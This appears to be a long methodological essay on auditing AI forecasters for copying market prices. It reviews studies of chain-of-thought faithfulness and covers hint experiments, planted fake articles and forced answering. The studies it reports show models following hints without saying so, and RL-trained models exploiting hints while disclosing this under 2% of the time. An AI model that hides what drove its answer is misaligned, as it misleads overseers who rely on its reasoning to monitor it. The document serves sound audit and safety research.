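The price can affect a forecast indirectly by changing how the model interprets the evidence. At a price of 40%, the model might treat the governor's call for patience as decisive, while at 60% it might dismiss the same speech as routine caution. The weight on the signal combines this indirect effect with any direct adjustment towards the price. It can exceed 1 if a higher price also leads the model to read every article more favourably.

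An auditor can partly separate the two effects by having the model take notes on the articles without seeing the price, then forecast from those notes and a price. If the weight is 0.8 in the ordinary setup and 0.5 with fixed notes, the difference suggests that the price also influenced how the model read the articles. The estimate is rough, because writing notes can itself change the forecast. Agents that search should also gather their evidence before seeing the price, since an agent that sees 40% may look for reasons against a cut and find different articles from one that sees 60%.

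A forecaster can read an article in light of the price without being biased, because the price helps show how much of the evidence is still new. If the price was 60% before the governor's speech and still 60% a day later, traders evidently didn't think the speech mattered much, and the forecaster may reasonably discount it. If the price fell to 40% after the speech, the forecaster should avoid counting the speech again. An auditor testing this should state when the market recorded each price, because prices from before and after the speech call for different forecasts.

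### Differences between questions

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that the model moves halfway to the price on every question, or that it copies the price on half of them and ignores it on the rest. The auditor needs the weight for each question to tell these apart, but those weights are noisy. With one run at each price and run-to-run variation of 0.2, each weight has a standard error of about 0.35. The average over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.025 if the questions are independent. So 400 runs are enough to measure the average precisely, but not to identify which forecasts the model copied.

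The spread of the weights can still show whether the model relies on the price more for some questions than for others. If the single-question weights have a standard deviation of 0.45, and noise alone would produce 0.35, the true weights have a standard deviation of about √(0.45² − 0.35²), or 0.28. The auditor can then use further runs on the questions with unusually high or low estimated weights.

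Price range is one likely source of such differences. Dominus finds that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and worst when it is close to 0 or 100%. The average Brier difference from the market varies by 0.035 between the best and worst price ranges, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A rational model might therefore put more weight on the price when a question is near-certain than when it is uncertain. Since half of ForecastBench's market questions are near-certain, a random sample could make a model look much more dependent on the price than it is on the questions where its judgment matters most.

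## How often models omit what moved them

The disclosure rate is the share of moved answers whose rationales acknowledge the influence. The main experiments measuring it use multiple-choice questions instead of forecasts, and hints instead of prices. A hint is a short addition to the prompt that points to one option. Like a price, it lets the model answer without working on the question.

### The hint experiment

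The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the written reasoning.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before giving a visible answer. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints in the table produced 10,276 switches. A language-model judge counted a hint as disclosed only if the reasoning mentioned it and depended on it.

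| Hint | What the prompt adds | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

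The overall rate was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained little of the difference.

The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. By Young's account, they added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, and these features changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. They found that the effect varied widely between tasks. The two tests can give different results because a model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out a hint that shaped that reasoning.

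### Anthropic's 2025 study and switches that happen by chance

The best-known disclosure rates come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The six hints were the user's opinion, an answer attributed to the model itself, a black square marking the option, metadata, leaked grading code and a notice of unauthorised access. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

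Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always answer the same way twice. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the other options. Suppose a question has four options and, after the hint, 20% of answers move to the hinted option and 6% move to the other two combined. Chance then accounts for about 3 of the 20 points, so the hint caused about 85% of the switches towards it. If the model acknowledges the hint in 34% of those switches, the corrected disclosure rate is 0.34 / 0.85, or 40%.

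This assumption fails when the hint is correct. Redwood Research's *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026) repeated the experiment on thirty models. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) When the researchers repeated questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had got wrong, again without a hint, it answered about 31% of them correctly. Chance switches therefore tend towards the right answer, and the correction removes too few of them. An auditor of forecasts doesn't need this assumption, because repeated runs at the same price measure chance movement directly.

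### Newer models

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several 2025 models that the models used hints too rarely for these tests to be informative. Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still followed hints, though newer ones did so less often. For example, Sonnet 4.5 followed the black square to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions.

In the same tests, open-weight reasoning models were the most likely to disclose the hints they followed. GPT-5 also disclosed them fairly often, but the newer GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely disclosed them. OpenAI publishes only summaries of its models' reasoning, and a summary can omit a mention of the hint. But the GPT-5 results also came from summaries, so the use of summaries can't explain the decline unless OpenAI changed how it produces them. An automated research system ran the experiments,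 and the author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, another replication, compares how often models follow a simple hint with how often they conceal it. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but concealed them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them at a moderate rate. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that weights the market price heavily will also be the least open about it.

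### Mentioning a hint and crediting it

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of hints in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. The choice of judge probably affects the rate as well. When Redwood had two Claude models judge the same R1 transcripts, the older one found much less disclosure, close to Anthropic's figure.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of judging Young's 10,276 switches. A keyword search gives a disclosure rate of 74.4%. The rate rises to 82.6% when a panel of language models also checks the cases without a keyword match. The strict judge used in the table gives 69.7%.

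The gap is largest for the professor hint. The models disclosed it 97.3% of the time by the keyword search and panel, but 53.9% by the strict judge. They nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. A forecaster could do the same by writing "the market is at 60%" and then arguing entirely from the articles. The auditor should report separately how often rationales mention the price and how often they give it as a reason for the forecast.

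The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appear | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Keywords suggesting that it had acknowledged a hint appeared in its thinking text in 93% of 819 cases, but never in its visible answers. The search probably overstates how often models acknowledged hints in their thinking, because the keywords include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", and long thinking text is more likely to contain them by chance. Even so, if the central-bank model's two paragraphs are its visible answer, an auditor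 should ask for the thinking text before concluding that the model never considered the price.

### How a market price differs from a hint

Like a hint, a supplied price points to an answer, and the auditor can change or remove it to see whether the model's answer changes. Using a price is legitimate, unlike using a leaked answer key, but Young's results don't suggest that models will disclose prices more readily for that reason. The two hints that most clearly involved cheating had the highest disclosure rates. Because a price is openly labelled, it is most like the professor hint, an opinion from a named and presumably well-informed source.

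Prices are also usually good guides to the outcome, whereas the hints in Young's experiment were always wrong. All thirty of Redwood's models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. When the researchers dropped questions that the models sometimes got right without help, the gap fell to 19 points. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

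These results suggest that models may disclose accurate prices less often than wrong hints. An innocent explanation could be that a model given a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, and the judge then can't tell whether the model still needed the hint. Likewise, the articles about the central bank will often support a forecast close to the market price.

A forecast can move part of the way towards a supplied probability. Multiple-choice experiments discard every case in which the answer stays the same, even if the hint made the model much more confident. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue. An auditor can see a forecast move from 55% to 58%, but has to decide how large a move counts and check that it exceeds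 the noise floor.

### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

Researchers disagree about what low disclosure rates mean for people who rely on written reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating that reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. The hint experiments are a serious problem for this practice, because if models often leave out the input that changed their answer, a reader can't rule out an input just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

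Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because a model's computation involves many influences at once and a short text has to leave some out. They tested three small models, sampling each question 128 times, and measured the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With a professor hint and k = 16, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference.

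This is weak reassurance for an auditor, who normally has one rationale per forecast. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a set of sixteen would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but any single response would still omit it 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's more useful finding is that a hint could change the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned it. In those cases, the reasoning helped produce the answer but still left out the information the auditor wanted. The published 2026 version claims only that the absence of hint words doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

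METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a stronger defence. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. A simple one might state the answer, while a harder one might require the model to count the characters in a phrase and add 4,002.

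METR then tested whether models could work out each clue without writing anything down. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it used to decode it. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was hard. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them, and that prompt may have encouraged more open reasoning.

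METR also had a language model judge whether a clue had been used, based only on the reasoning and the answer. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on simple clues. These results are less surprising given that the problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a valid derivation would stand out. A copied forecast of 61% might not stand out, because a rationale about inflation and interest rates doesn't derive that number the way a solution derives an integer.

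*LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable When Being Unfaithful Requires* reports a similar pattern across 11 models from six families. Models followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but this was not true of hints that required computation. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* may explain why. It suggests that models write down what helps them reach an answer, and that mentioning the source of a hint often doesn't help. A model has to write out steps to decode a difficult hint, but it can use "the answer is A" without mentioning it.

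### Which case forecasting resembles

A model can use the line "A prediction market puts the chance at 60%" without any calculation. METR found that the three clues it took from Anthropic's work were simple enough for its models to use without written reasoning, and a plainly stated probability is at least as simple. METR's near-perfect results for difficult clues therefore don't apply to such probabilities.

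Weighing four articles may well require written reasoning, however, so the model may need to write to reach a forecast but not to use the price. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of case with medical diagnoses in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B a patient's details and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They selected patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of choosing the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, then removed one detail at a time and sampled 1,000 responses with and without that detail.

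The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct answers, and an entry recording a query about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either detail in its written reasoning. A judge identified which details the reasoning used, and Bürger and colleagues confirmed samples of its decisions by hand. The main results come from a small model, and the largest one they tested had 31 billion parameters. They also assume that any detail with a substantial effect is important enough to mention.

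The researchers then tested how these details affected the answer. They took reasoning written without the detail, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and added the detail to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence came from changes to the reasoning. A price could work the same way, by changing how the model reads the articles. The rationale might then describe every article accurately without showing the price's effect.

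This is consistent with METR's finding. Bürger and colleagues expect models to reveal an influence if processing the influence itself takes enough consecutive steps. An auditor could create this situation by giving the price in a form the model has to decode, such as several related contract prices that it has to combine. Arithmetic on those prices in the reasoning would show that the model processed the price, but not how often it would disclose a price stated plainly as 60%.

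### Judges that explain a label

Language models that judge texts can also produce explanations that follow an irrelevant label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and the other by older software. They kept the summaries the same but hid the labels, showed the correct ones, swapped them, or attached credible-looking badges that carried no information. The labels and badges substantially changed the verdicts and the explanations.

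One of their measures, which would suit forecasts well, is how much the explanation changes in cases where swapping the labels leaves the verdict unchanged. An auditor could similarly raise the price from 40% to 60%, select the forecasts that stay near 55%, and check whether the rationales now treat the same articles differently. Some changes would be reasonable because a price, unlike a badge, carries information.

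Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect of the labels by making the judge write notes with quotations from the source, then locking those notes before it scored the summaries. A forecaster that takes notes before seeing the price follows much the same procedure. The effect of the labels is also a reason to hide the gap between forecast and price from machine judges as well as human coders.

### Applying hint results to prices

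Hint experiments give an auditor good reason not to assume a forecast is independent of the price just because the rationale doesn't mention it. They don't show how often models disclose the influence of prices. Even for the same models, Young's disclosure rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% depending on the hint. Other fields offer little evidence on this question. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study that tested the causal role of written reasoning, and it also used multiple-choice questions.

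Borrowing a disclosure rate from one study rather than another can change the conclusion considerably. In the earlier example of 1,000 forecasts, the price moved 400, and 510 of the other 600 had rationales that didn't mention it. If the model disclosed the price in 39% of the 400, DeepSeek-R1's rate in Anthropic's study, the price would have moved 32% of the forecasts whose rationales didn't mention it. At 74.8%, Young's rate for the same model, the figure would be 17%. Neither figure would show whether the model was right to use the price.

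An auditor can measure the rate directly with a method that Bürger and colleagues use. It compares how often the model gives a chosen answer with and without the input:

minimum share caused by the input = (rate with input − rate without input) / rate with input.

For the central-bank question, suppose the chosen answer is any forecast between 58% and 62%, and the model gives such a forecast in 45 of 100 runs with the price and 9 of 100 without it. The price then accounts for at least 45 − 9 = 36 of the 45 forecasts, or 80%. If 18 of the 45 rationales list the price as an influence, the model's disclosure rate is at most 18 / 36, or 50%.

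The auditor should choose the range before seeing the results and repeat the test on many questions. The calculation assumes that adding the price doesn't make the model more likely to reach that range for unrelated reasons. It also gives only the number of forecasts the price produced, 36 of the 45, and doesn't identify which ones.

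## Removing and planting evidence

Because a copier and a forecaster that updates well can give the price the same weight, the auditor also has to hold the price fixed and change the evidence. The auditor can delete an article the model would normally see or plant one written for the test. The resulting change in the forecast is the *response to evidence*. The model writes a new rationale each time, so the auditor can also check whether the reasoning changes along with the forecast.

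### Deleting one article at a time

For the central-bank question, the auditor runs the full prompt several times, then runs four shorter versions, each missing one of the four articles. Suppose the average forecast drops from 61% to 54% without the wage report. The report evidently affected the forecast, so a faithful rationale for the full prompt would mention it, and the rationales for the shorter prompt would give different reasons. If the two sets of rationales read the same, the report changed the forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

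In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting and built by Eternis, where some of the researchers work. The questions have short free-form answers, such as the name of the court where a hearing will take place. The model reads up to five news articles, then gives an answer and the probability that its answer is right.

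The researchers deleted articles one at a time from 354 questions that had at least one article, for a total of 1,303 removals. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. To measure changes in the reasoning, they compared the wording of the rationales with and without the article, then subtracted the variation among the three rationales for the full prompt. A score above zero means the wording changed more than it does between repeated runs of the full prompt.

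Removals that moved the forecast further also tended to change the wording more, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would mean the removals had the same ranking on both measures). The probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the wording changed no more than it ordinarily varies. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence.

### Could chance explain the silent removals?

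The researchers ran the unmodified prompts through the same pipeline as the shortened ones, so a difference in software or settings can't explain the results. They also measured how much the wording varies between unmodified runs, but they report no such baseline for the probability. The paper therefore doesn't show how often two averages from the same prompt would differ by more than five points.

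Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The average of three runs has a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 4.1. Even if no article had any effect, the averages would differ by more than five points 22% of the time, and about 290 of the 1,303 removals would look influential. With a standard deviation of 6.6 points, chance alone would produce all 460.

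A spread of that size is plausible for a small model. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a news-reading forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same 500 questions. Its forecasts differed by an average of six percentage points between runs, even though each was the median of five samples, and 12% moved from one side of 50% to the other. Some of the difference may have come from the runs retrieving different articles.

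False alarms matter for the 23% figure because we shouldn't expect the rationale to change when a removal passes the threshold by chance. Suppose 220 removals really moved the forecast by more than five points and the other 1,083 had no effect. About 240 of the others would pass the threshold by chance, which gives the observed total of 460. If the wording score for these 240 were equally likely to fall above or below zero, they would produce 120 silent cases, more than the 107 that the study found.

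This doesn't show that all 107 are noise. Deleting an article probably changes the wording a little even when the forecast stays the same, so fewer than half of the false alarms would be silent. If the wording also stayed the same in about 23% of the 843 removals that moved the probability by five points or less, the silent cases would be no evidence of hidden influence. The paper doesn't report that share.

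All the removals for a question also share one set of three unmodified runs. If those runs happen to give high probabilities, every article for that question will look influential. An auditor can measure the false-alarm rate by running each unmodified prompt in two separate batches and counting how often their averages differ by more than the threshold.

### Similar wording and different reasoning

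Sarfati and colleagues measure similarity as the average of two scores, neither of which depends on what the texts mean. The first, the Jaccard score, is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. The second compares sequences of characters.

"The speech makes a cut likely" and "The speech makes a cut unlikely" share five of seven distinct words, a Jaccard score of 0.71, although they have opposite meanings. "After the governor's remarks, easing looks probable" shares one of twelve with the first sentence, a score of 0.08, although it means roughly the same thing. An auditor relying on this score could therefore miss a rationale in which the reading of an article had been reversed, and could mistake a harmless paraphrase for a change.

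Deleting an article can also change a rationale's wording, because the researchers renumbered the remaining articles. A rationale that had cited "Article 4" might now cite "Article 3", which would make silent influence look rarer than it is. An auditor would do better to have a judge code each rationale's claims and the role of each article, without telling the judge which prompt produced the rationale.

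Another problem is that the stated probability applies to whichever answer the model gives. If deleting an article makes the model switch from one court at 60% to another at 60%, the study records no change in the forecast, even though the answer has changed. The probability can also change only because the model has named a different court. Switches are common even without a deletion. At the most consistent setting that Sarfati and colleagues tried, only 66% of the runs on a question gave its most common answer. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem.

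### Planting a misleading article

Deleting evidence can test only what is already in the prompt. To test stronger or more specific news, the auditor can write an article and insert it. For example, the auditor might add a report to the central-bank prompt that the governor has ruled out a cut. The article should appear only in the test prompt, because people might believe it if it were published online.

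Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The same model then judged whether each rationale cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected the claim. The results were:

| | Rationale mentions the article | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast doesn't follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

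The model was easy to mislead, but it usually cited its source. The forecast followed the article without citing it on only 12 questions, which is 2.5% of all questions and 2.9% of those where it followed the article.

The researchers warn against comparing this 2.9% with the 23% from the deletion test, because the two rates have different denominators. The 2.9% is a share of questions, while the 23% is a share of the article removals that moved the probability by more than five points, and one question can contribute several of those removals. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't show that models hide the influence of real news more often than that of false news.

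The tests also define silence differently. In the deletion test, a rationale is silent if its wording hardly changes. In the planting test, a question is silent only if none of its three rationales mentions the article. If each rationale independently had a 30% chance of omitting the article, all three would omit it on 2.7% of questions. The planting rule hid little silent influence here, because only 3.8% of the individual responses that followed the article failed to mention it, but it could hide a good deal in another model.

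Planted articles also differ from real ones. A planted article makes a striking claim about the exact question, so a model that uses it will naturally mention it, whereas a real article may shift the forecast through a background detail that seems too minor to mention. So a model's disclosure that it used a planted article, like METR's results for difficult clues, is weak evidence that it would disclose using a plainly stated price.

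Larger models similarly cited planted news as a reason for their forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed planted articles to several current models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A language-model judge read the rationales from three models in a simple forecasting system that searched once. The planted event was the stated reason for the forecast in 95% of the rationales, and only about 6% expressed doubt that the event was real.

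### What to compare a planted article with

A forecast may change after planting simply because the prompt now contains another article. In their control runs, Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles per question, giving equal weight to Yes and No. These raised the average forecast by three to seven points, depending on the forecaster. For one forecaster, five articles arguing for Yes raised the forecast by 21.5 points and five arguing for No lowered it by 9.7, so it seems much more responsive to evidence for Yes. But the balanced articles alone raised its forecast by 3.6 points, and relative to that baseline the effects are a rise of 17.9 points and a fall of 13.3.

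The same bias could affect deletion. If more articles make a model lean towards Yes, removing any article will lower the forecast, whatever its content. The auditor can replace the deleted article with a neutral one of similar length, so the number of articles stays the same.

Zhang and Stadie used genuine news as their control. On stock questions, the planted article changed the model's decision (up, down or no call) in 64% of runs, and a genuine article in the same position changed it in 22%. On prediction-market questions, the planted article moved the forecast across the 50% line in 52% of cases, and the genuine one did so in 17%. Some of the changes after genuine news were presumably justified, so subtracting the genuine-news rate removes more than the effect of adding a document. An auditor can use both controls, along with repeated runs of the original prompt.

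### Deleting what the rationale cites

The auditor can also test a rationale's own account by deleting every passage it cites. Let f(x) be the forecast from the full text x, and r the cited passages. Two measures follow:

comprehensiveness = average of |f(x) − f(x without r)|

sufficiency = average of |f(x) − f(r alone)|

If the forecast depends on the cited passages, deleting them should change it a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those passages should change it little (low sufficiency). Both scores need to be compared with scores for random passages of about the same number and length, since a model may react to any missing text.

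Comprehensiveness can miss evidence that points in opposite directions. Suppose the low inflation reading adds 0.50 to the log-odds of the central-bank forecast and the governor's speech subtracts 0.45. Deleting the first lowers the forecast from 61% to 49%, and deleting the second raises it to 71%. Deleting both leaves it at 60%. An auditor who only deleted both might conclude that neither mattered, so the auditor should also delete the passages one by one.

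A copier can look faithful on sufficiency alone. If the price stays in the prompt, the copier will answer 61% whether it sees only the cited passages, all the articles or none. Its sufficiency score is therefore a perfect 0, but its comprehensiveness score is also 0, which shows that its forecast doesn't depend on the cited passages.

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) applied both measures to forecasts of whether registered clinical trials would finish or stop early. Each model read a trial's protocol, gave a probability and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. Shen then edited the protocol and asked again. The table gives the average change in the probability, in percentage points, over 250 protocols.

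| | Cited passages deleted | Random passages deleted | Only cited passages kept | Only random passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 15.2 | 11.0 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 10.9 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

Deleting the cited passages affected the forecasts only slightly more than deleting random ones. The figures for random passages include ordinary run-to-run variation, so they don't measure how much a random passage matters. When the forecast changed after cited evidence was deleted, it moved in the expected direction about 73% of the time for both models.

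Deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability on 37% of protocols after losing the evidence it had cited, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6-terra. Rounding explains some of deepseek's unchanged forecasts, because the model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, which would hide many small shifts. But if the changes followed a bell curve with the reported average of 15.2 points, rounding to the nearest 5% would leave only about 10% of forecasts unchanged. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the 37%, unless the model used a few of its 14 values much more often than the others.

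Missing quotations may explain some of the rest. About a sixth of the passages the models claimed to quote could not be found in the protocol, so Shen could not delete them. The models may also have relied on other parts of the text. The 37% figure shows that the model could often reach the same answer without the evidence it had cited. It does not measure copying, because the protocols contained no ready-made probability to copy.

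### When several articles report the same fact

Suppose two of the central-bank articles report the low inflation reading. The model forecasts 50% without either article and 60% with one or both. Deleting either article alone leaves the forecast at 60%, because the other still reports the reading. Testing the articles one at a time therefore shows no effect, although together they raise the forecast by ten percentage points.

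The auditor can avoid this by grouping articles according to the facts they report and deleting a whole group at once. Adding each article separately to an empty prompt makes each appear to account for ten points, or 20 in total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an article's effect over every order in which the articles could be added, which gives each article five points. Calculating it takes 16 versions of the prompt for four articles but 1,024 for ten, so grouping is usually more practical.

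Repetition can be common even within one document. Shen built a statistical model that predicts a trial's outcome from features of the protocol and quotes one passage for each feature. On the completion task, 42% of the features it cited also appeared elsewhere in the same protocol, so deleting only the quoted passage understated how much the prediction depended on the feature.

The model may also have learned the deleted fact in training. If the inflation figure came out before the model's training ended, deleting every article about it may not change the forecast. In other cases the model may fill the gap with a guess. When Wu and colleagues removed the list of neighbouring atoms from a crystal description, the model's answer changed from cobalt to oxygen, although nothing left in the description supported oxygen. A change after a deletion may therefore reflect a new guess as well as the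 loss of the old evidence.

### News the traders have already read

An article is also redundant if traders read it before the price settled, because the price already reflects it. These tests are easiest to misread in this case. A forecaster who trusts the price should give the same answer with or without the article, so an auditor who deletes it and sees no change can't tell this forecaster from one who copies the price.

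Lu and Zhang's results show that older news may add little. Their small models read only articles collected before the date of the market price and did not see the price. Their Brier scores were between 0.184 and 0.250, much worse than the price's 0.074. Answering 15% every time, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.127. Given the price, these models would have forecast best by ignoring almost everything they had read.

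A test for copying therefore needs evidence newer than the price. On ForecastBench, the auditor can pair the frozen price with an article from the ten days between the freeze date and the due date. The market's later movement shows roughly how much the article should change the forecast. If the price rose from 60% to 72% after the article appeared, it moved by 0.54 in log-odds. A model that reads the article and goes only from 60% to 61% moves by 0.04. Other news may have contributed to the market's move, so the comparison is more reliable when averaged over many questions.

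The market price can't already reflect planted news, because no trader has seen it. But the model may treat the news as priced in, so the prompt should give the dates of both the price and the article, with the article clearly later.

The auditor can separately test whether a forecaster accounts for what traders already know by running the same article with two dates, one before the price and one after. Suppose the price is 60% and the article would double the odds of a cut if traders hadn't seen it. The forecaster should answer 75% when the article is newer than the price and about 60% when it is older. A model that copies the price answers 60% both times. A model that answers 75% both times responds to evidence but double-counts old news, which the price already reflects.

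### Changing the price and the evidence together

The most informative design varies both the price and the evidence. The auditor prepares four versions of the prompt, with a price of 40% or 60%, and with or without an article newer than the price. Changing the price shows how much weight the forecaster puts on it, and adding the article shows how the forecaster responds to evidence. The table shows what four simple forecasters would do, again assuming that the article doubles the odds. The arrows show how adding the article changes each forecast.

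| | Responds to new evidence | Doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal near 1 | Updater: 40% → 57%, 60% → 75% | Copier: 40% → 40%, 60% → 60% |
| Weight on the signal near 0 | Independent reasoner: 55% → 71% at either price | Fixed guesser: 50% → 50% at either price |

The fixed guesser always gives the same answer, perhaps a base rate it learned in training. Without the evidence test, it would look like the independent reasoner, because both ignore the price. The adjuster and the deferrer from the original central-bank example are both updaters.

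Combining the two tests also takes half as many runs as two separate experiments with the same precision. With ten runs of each of the four versions and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the standard error is 0.06 for the response to evidence and 0.08 for the weight on the signal. Those 40 runs are enough to place a clear case in the right cell, since the article should move an updater by 0.69.

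The auditor should report the weight with and without the article separately, because an average can hide a difference between the two. Suppose a model repeats the price when there is no fresh news but forecasts 66% at either price once it has the article. Its weight is 1 without the article and 0 with it, so the average of 0.5 describes neither case. This model copies in the ordinary case and reasons from the evidence when the news is important enough. Repeating the test with a mild article and a dramatic one would show how important the news has to be.

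Another experiment by Shen comes close to comparing a supplied probability with evidence. On its own, deepseek-v4-flash predicted trial completion with a balanced accuracy of 61.0% (the average of its accuracy on completed and terminated trials). It reached 65.7% when given the statistical model's predicted outcome and probability, close to the statistical model's own 65.2%. It reached 71.2% when given a list of the features behind that prediction and how strongly past data linked each one to completion or termination.

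We would expect this result if the model copied the supplied prediction but reasoned from the list. Similar accuracy doesn't prove copying, since the model and the supplied prediction could be wrong about different trials. Shen also used the same 250 protocols to choose the best way of presenting the evidence for each task, which probably makes the 71.2% too high. When Shen reversed the direction of every item in the list, the model's accuracy fell to 18.2 points below its unaided accuracy, so it clearly responded to the evidence, even when the evidence was wrong.

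A gullible forecaster would therefore get the same result as an updater. In Lu and Zhang's tests, planted articles raised the forecast by about 21 points whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, partly because models anchored on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest reports. The auditor can check for gullibility by attributing the same claim first to an official announcement and then, in a separate run, to an anonymous rumour. A forecaster that weighs evidence should change its forecast less in response to the rumour.

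## Early answers and internal activations

Changing the price or the articles shows an auditor what affects a forecast, but not when the model settled on that forecast or whether the written reasoning helped produce it. An auditor who controls how the model starts its response can test this by making the model answer before it reasons. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can also examine the calculations behind the answer.

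### Making the model answer first

In *forced answering*, the auditor runs each question in two ways. In the free run, the model reasons before answering. In the forced run, the auditor starts the response with an empty reasoning section and an open answer field, so the model has to answer straight away. The method comes from the 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short.

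Sarfati and colleagues tried this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger relative of the 8B model in their deletion tests, with ten runs of each kind per question. On the 302 test questions, the forced answer matched the most common free answer 67% of the time. The model's average confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions.

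Free runs of the same question can disagree with each other, as they often did with the 8B model. If the 32B model varies as much, some of the mismatches would have occurred without forcing, and the 67% understates how often the answer was already settled. To get a baseline for the 67%, an auditor can compare two batches of free runs.

Reasoning seldom helped when it changed the answer. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on only 4% of questions and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer on 72%.

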